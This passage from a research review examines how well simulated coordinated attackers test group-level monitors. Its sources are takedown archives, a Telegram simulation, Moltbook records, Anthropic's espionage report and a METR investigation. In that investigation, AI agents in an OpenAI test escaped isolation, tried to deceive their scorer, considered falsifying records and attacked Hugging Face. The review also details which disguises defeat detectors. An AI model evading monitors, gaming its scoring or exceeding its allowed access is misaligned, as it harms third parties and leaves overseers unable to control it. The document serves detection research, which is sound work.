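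Language models complicate the test because their training data may include reports of the later campaigns. A simulator built on records up to 2020 but run on a model trained in 2025 could reproduce a 2022 operation from news reports. The cutoff therefore has to fall after the model's training data ends, which leaves only recent campaigns to test against. Some records are recent enough, such as Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes a case from September 2025. The malware library Malpedia also lists 37 group labels under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. But the 2025 report contains no histories of individual accounts, so researchers could compare a simulation only with the broad features of that case.

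None of the attacker simulations discussed so far has been tested this way. Tian and Rizoiu came closest by training detectors on campaigns from 2018 and 2019 and testing them on campaigns from 2021. But their result is about detectors, and a detector can catch a later campaign even if the simulation never contained that campaign's strategy.

### What takedown archives leave out

Takedown archives are the largest source of account histories for this kind of test. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a public dataset that combines the histories of accounts removed from Twitter with those of control accounts. These controls used the same hashtags at about the same time but had no known link to the campaign.

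The 19 archived campaigns that Di Marco and colleagues analysed varied widely in size. They built a retweet network for each campaign, discarded weak links and kept the largest connected part, which left between 7 and 2,148 coordinated accounts per campaign, with a median of 140. The campaigns also differed in how well they had placed their accounts. When they simulated the spread of a message from those accounts, several campaigns reached at least as many users as an equal number of accounts chosen for their central position, while others reached far fewer.

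However, the archives contain only campaigns that the platform caught. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) describes labels taken from platform removals as incomplete and "biased towards what platforms already detect". This bias can be large. Suppose 60 campaigns use bursts and 40 use splits, and the platform catches 80 percent of the bursts but only 10 percent of the splits. Its archive will hold 48 bursts and 4 splits, so splits will make up about 8 percent of the archive, although they are 40 percent of the real campaigns.

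A simulator cloned from this archive would initially use splits about 8 percent of the time. If the platform had caught no splits, the clone would never use them unless it learned to in later training. A penalty for moving away from archived behaviour, like the one Tian and Rizoiu applied to their cloned attackers, makes that less likely.

The archive would also make monitors look better than they are. The platform's own detector misses 48 of the 100 campaigns, but it would catch every campaign in the archive because the archive contains only campaigns it caught. A second monitor with the same error rates but independent mistakes would miss about 25 percent of the archived campaigns and 48 percent of all campaigns. Some of the control accounts may also belong to campaigns that nobody has caught, and a monitor that correctly flags them will appear to have raised false alarms.

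Testing on later records does not remove this bias, because those records also include only campaigns that were detected. Researchers should sort campaigns by when they were active rather than when they were removed, since a campaign removed in 2021 may have started years earlier and escaped detection until the platform improved its methods. Campaigns that a platform discovers late are especially useful because they show what its earlier detectors missed.

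Records from other sources, such as leaks, journalists or victims, can help estimate roughly how many campaigns an archive is missing. Suppose a platform finds 50 campaigns, journalists find 20, and 10 are on both lists. The platform found half of the journalists' campaigns. If the two searches were independent, this would suggest that it finds half of all campaigns, for a total of about 100. But well-hidden campaigns are hard for both to find, so the true total would probably be higher.

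### How real accounts change

Some archived accounts changed their behavior over time. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, measured how accounts in 32 campaigns changed. They wrote each account's history as two strings of symbols, one for its actions, such as posting, resharing and replying, and one for what its posts contained, such as text, links or hashtags. In the version that worked best on these campaigns, they split the history into sessions wherever the account paused for more than an hour, then compared each session with the next.

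They measured the difference between two sessions by compressing them like computer files. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed length of a string *x*, the distance between sessions *a* and *b* is *C*(*ab*), the compressed length of the two joined together, minus the smaller of *C*(*a*) and *C*(*b*), all divided by the larger. If the sessions compress to 40 and 50 bytes separately and to 60 bytes together, the distance is (60 − 40)/50 = 0.4. Two sessions that repeat the same pattern have a distance near 0, because the second adds almost nothing to the compressed file.

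Accounts in the same campaign tended to change in similar ways, and those ways differed between campaigns. A classifier that used only the distribution of these distances had an average F1 of 0.88, ranging from 0.71 for a Qatari campaign to 1.00 for one Chinese and one Venezuelan campaign. A detector that looked for synchronised activity averaged 0.76. Detectors based on shared hashtags and shared retweets averaged 0.56 and 0.53, both below the roughly 0.67 that flagging every account would score in a balanced test.

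When members of a group change their habits together, they may leave a new trace that a group-level monitor can use, so adapting does not always help the attacker. Also, a simulator fitted to how one campaign changed may not reproduce how another did.

Ariyarathne and colleagues held out one account at a time, so the training data still included the other accounts in its campaign. The high scores therefore do not show that the classifier would recognise a new campaign. The researchers also cannot tell why an account changed. Its operator may have wanted to avoid detection, but may equally have given the account a new job.

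The study measured the order of actions and the kinds of content, but did not directly measure changes in wording or exact posting intervals. For those, Ariyarathne and colleagues cite earlier research, which found that coordinated accounts adjust their posting intervals and imitate the language of genuine communities. Real operators therefore change both timing and disguise, as simulations of adaptive attackers assume, but the evidence does not show how quickly they do it or how many different changes they try.

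### A simulation fitted to real Telegram channels

TeleTwin simulates discussion on the messaging service Telegram. Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels that covered the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran. They built the simulation from messages sent between March and May 2025 and compared it with what the channels did from June to August, a period that included the Iran–Israel war in June. This split between training and testing periods resembles a test by date, although the channels were ordinary ones.

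The language model Qwen2.5-72B played 100 of the channels. Antonakaki and Ioannidis matched each simulated channel to its real counterpart's language, posting rate, daily rhythm and rate of forwarding other channels' messages, and gave the model eight of the real channel's posts as examples. They replayed the real messages of 20 official and state-media channels so that news could enter the simulation. They did not model subscribers, views, reactions or posts without text. They also left out messages forwarded from channels outside the collection, although these make up about half of all real forwards.

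The rates came from data because the model did not follow instructions about them. The share of messages forwarded ranged from 2 to 24 percent with small changes in the wording of the instructions, while the real share was about 10 percent. Simulations of attackers may have the same problem if researchers tell agents to post rarely or vary their timing and assume that they do.

The table compares TeleTwin with a simple statistical model that reuses each channel's old posts and makes the channels post more when official sources post more.

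| June to August 2025 | TeleTwin | Statistical model | Real channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the real daily number of messages about the conflict | 0.86 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Messages about the conflict on the first day of the June war, relative to the week before | 2.2 times | 1.4 times | 10.6 times |
| Share of messages about the conflict | 52% | 22% | 27% |
| Share of forwarded messages that at least four channels passed on | 3.2% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
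| Overlap with real forwarding links | 0.22 | 0.43 | 1 |

TeleTwin followed the rise and fall of attention better than the statistical model, although nobody told its agents that a war had begun. But it greatly underestimated attention on the first day, and its channels forwarded from the wrong sources. The agents also talked about the conflict too much and converged on the same messages. Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute most of these failures to the simulated channels being more alike than the real ones.

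### How detectors fared

Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested detectors by writing artificial campaigns about fictional organisations and rumours and adding them to the real messages. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels, which mixed campaign posts with ten ordinary posts a day. Each detector ranked all the channels by how suspicious they looked. The table gives each detector's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

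| Detector looks for | Favourable case | AUC | Harder case | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | All channels post the same text | 1.00 | Each channel uses its own wording | 0.36–0.53 |
| Simultaneous posts | Channels post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Shared links | Posts carry the same link | 1.00 | Posts carry no link | Uninformative |
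| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague campaign post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

The detector that compared meanings did best, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. Its scores in the harder case overstate how well it would work in practice. If an analyst reviewed the ten most suspicious channels, one or fewer on average would belong to the campaign. For the hardest campaign, a threshold low enough to catch eight of the 10 campaign channels also flagged 16.6 percent of the 195 real ones, or about 32 false alarms. The detector wrongly flagged mostly channels that relay the same sources, including 30 percent of those offering alternative views of geopolitics, compared with 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels.

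Every detector failed when Antonakaki and Ioannidis placed campaigns inside TeleTwin itself. The detector that compared meanings had an AUC of about 0.6 on a type of campaign that it had identified perfectly among real messages. The detectors failed mainly because all the simulated agents responded to the same news in the style of the same model, which made innocent channels look suspiciously similar. Their median similarity score was 6.1 in TeleTwin, about 40 times the 0.14 in the real data. Campaign channels were also harder to spot because they published ordinary posts more often there, an average of 45.5 a day.

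Similarities in a language model's output can therefore make a monitor look either worse or better than it is. In TeleTwin, they made innocent channels look coordinated, which lowered the detectors' measured performance. In the earlier example, repetition raised the monitor's score because all 100 campaigns used the same disguise.

In the simulations, when five innocent channels followed each campaign channel, 10 to 15 innocent channels began to repeat the campaign's claims in their own words, and the monitor wrongly flagged some of them. A simulation with a fixed set of innocent posts would not produce these false alarms.

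### Whether simulated accounts resemble real ones

Few simulations have been tested in as much detail as TeleTwin. Antonakaki and Ioannidis note that researchers have mostly presented earlier simulated platforms through descriptive case studies, without comparing them with real data held back for testing.

They also trained a classifier to distinguish simulated posts from real posts by the same channels, using short sequences of letters. Its AUC was 0.96 in both English and Russian, so the simulated posts were easy to distinguish from real ones. Part of the difference comes from the change of period, but a comparison of real posts from March to May with later real posts gave an AUC of only about 0.66. The result comes from a single model and may not hold for newer ones.

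A simulation can also be hard for detectors to handle without being realistic. Detectors trained on older collections of bots lost accuracy on the accounts simulated in BotSim. That could mean the simulated accounts are better disguised than real ones, or only that they differ from the accounts in the training data.

One real botnet was easier to detect than many simulated ones. Its 1,140 accounts used ChatGPT to write posts, including cryptocurrency scams. In tests by Ariyarathne and colleagues, the detector based on shared retweets and the one based on synchronised activity each had an F1 of 0.99. The operators could use a language model to vary their text, but their accounts still reposted the same material on similar schedules. However, researchers could study this botnet only because someone had found it, and a more careful one might be missing from the data.

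### What ordinary users reveal about attackers

Unrealistic innocent accounts distort a monitor's miss rate as well as its false-positive rate, because researchers usually set the threshold to flag a fixed share of innocent accounts.

But even a perfect match to ordinary users would give little information about which strategies attackers will choose. Ordinary channels respond to news and to their readers, and most have no reason to respond to a detector. Attackers may change their behaviour because a platform has introduced a new detector, so a model that correctly predicts ordinary channels from one season to the next could still be wrong about attackers. TeleTwin's campaigns also came from 20 configurations that the researchers chose in advance, so they test known disguises in a controlled way but could not learn new ones.

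Data on ordinary users can indirectly show which disguises would be plausible, because an attacker who wants to blend in has to imitate someone. If many innocent channels repost the same agency's reports within minutes, a campaign can do so too without standing out. The data cannot show whether an operator would think of this or consider it worth the effort.

TeleTwin's agents became too similar even though each had the description, habits and sample posts of a different real channel. Attackers built by the same method from the profiles of different archived campaigns might well converge too, which would make them less varied than the campaigns in the archive.

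### Coordination among agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, provides records of agents interacting outside a laboratory. MoltGraph covers 30 days in January and February 2026 and includes 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments. Mukherjee and colleagues counted it as an episode of coordination when at least five agents responded to the same post within ten minutes. They found 5,479 such episodes, with an average of 8.8 agents each.

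Mukherjee and colleagues describe coordination on Moltbook as brief and sudden, but their definition partly guarantees this, since a group whose members responded an hour apart would not count. The number of episodes also depends heavily on the definition, ranging from 2,058 to 7,485 with other choices of group size and time window. The reported durations are inconsistent too. The paper gives an average of about four minutes and says that 98.33 percent of episodes lasted less than a day. If the remaining 1.67 percent lasted at least a day, they alone would bring the mean to at least 24 minutes, so the "average" may be a median.

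The labels for suspicious coordination have a similar weakness. A post or comment received a positive label if Moltbook had marked it as spam and several agents had responded to it within a short period. An agent received a positive label if it repeatedly took part in these bursts of responses. No person checked the labels, and Mukherjee and colleagues warn that agents without a positive label are not necessarily innocent. A detector trained on these labels would learn to find spam that Moltbook's filter already catches and that quickly draws responses from several agents.

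Some of the coordination came from the platform itself. One X account, belonging to Moltbook's creator, was linked to 2,328 agents, many of them used for maintenance and testing. Coordinated posts received 506 percent more early responses than similar uncoordinated posts. When Mukherjee and colleagues excluded activity linked to the platform, that figure fell to 365 percent, and the increase in how often posts appeared in feeds fell from 243 to 105 percent. MoltGraph is useful for studying how quickly agents respond to one another, and therefore how often a monitor that tracks timing would raise false alarms. Because nobody knows which agents were attackers, it is much less useful for judging the range of attackers' strategies.

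### An espionage campaign

Anthropic's 2025 report describes attackers with a known aim. In mid-September 2025, the company detected an operation that used its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful.

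The operators used software that split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate AI agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from investigation to attack. The operators had to verify the agents' findings, which were sometimes exaggerated or invented.

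The disguise worked until the sustained activity triggered detection. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second. After the detection, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. One discovery thus led to other members of a real campaign, though Anthropic does not report how many accounts there were or how it connected them.

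The attackers in this campaign divided a harmful job into parts and presented it as ordinary technical work, as did the human testers in the study by Brown and colleagues. The study therefore covered at least part of a real campaign. This match would not count as a success in a test by date, because the case was public before Brown and colleagues published their study. The account also comes entirely from Anthropic, which could see only how the attackers used its own models.

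### The Hugging Face incident

The second case involved AI agents that no hostile operator controlled. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on computer security exercises when many of them began working together and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its examination of the incident as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

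OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received exercises that were unintentionally impossible and were looking for a way to deceive the program that scored their work. According to METR, the attack grew out of this effort and was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

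The group developed its own division of work. One agent became the main coordinator and sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active. Agents often passed parts of these assignments on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Its share of assignments fell from about 20 percent on 9 July to about 5 percent on 11 July, as other coordinators became more active around the attack. The agents also agreed on signals for claiming, pausing and vetoing work, but conflicts still occurred.

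Some agents volunteered for experiments that would help the group but could make them fail their own exercises, and others recruited agents that had little time left for these experiments. An attacker trained to maximise its own reward, like each account in IO-AI, would have no reason to take this risk for the group.

Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion, detected and analysed it largely with its own AI, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). SecurityBrief UK reports that a language model sorted warnings from the company's security systems, and that combining several of these signals revealed the attack. Investigators then used AI agents to reconstruct it from a log of more than 17,000 events. Like a group-level monitor, this system used many separate signals, but it checked for damage to Hugging Face's own systems and did not have to identify which agents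 were working together.

METR's evidence has an advantage over takedown archives because the message board shows how the agents divided their work, including agents that never took part in the attack. METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, so its percentages are approximate. The incident provides little evidence on how such a group would evade a group-level monitor. In the cases METR reviewed, agents that considered falsifying their records wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people watching for coordination.

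### What the simulations contain

The table lists features of these real records and whether the simulations described above include them.

| Feature | Where it occurred | In the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| A coordinator divides the work | Both cases | Yes, in Ren's groups with a leader and in the campaigns simulated by Brown and colleagues |
| Members pass their work on to others | Hugging Face incident | No |
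| Isolated agents find one another | Hugging Face incident | No, the designers choose the group |
| The group grows during the campaign | Hugging Face incident | Partly, La Gatta's controllers could bring in reserve bots |
| Coordinators change during the campaign | Hugging Face incident | No |
| Members give up their own success for the group | Hugging Face incident | Not measured |
| People approve important steps | Espionage campaign | No |
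| Groups range from a few accounts to thousands | Takedown archives | Partly, Ren and colleagues tried 1 to 100 attackers |

Orlando and colleagues came closest to letting coordination develop without a plan, but even they decided in advance which agents belonged to the campaign. The simulations mainly vary what a fixed group posts and when, and most of the features they lack concern how a group forms and reorganises itself. Comparing them with just two well-documented cases revealed several omissions, which suggests that they cover a fairly small part of what real groups do.

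It is harder to tell whether the omissions make the measured miss rates too low, because some of the missing features could make a group easier to catch. Passing work from agent to agent creates more messages to link, and a growing group gives a clustering monitor more evidence. But a monitor that connects accounts through their shared history may do badly when most members are new.

Researchers could check the simulations by replaying records of the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI would have to share. They would mix the recorded actions of the agents in the incident with those of innocent agents, feed them to several group-level monitors in the original order, and measure how soon each monitor raised an alarm. Because the replayed agents could not react to the monitor, the test would give a miss rate for one real course of events, which researchers could compare directly with the rates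 from simulated groups.
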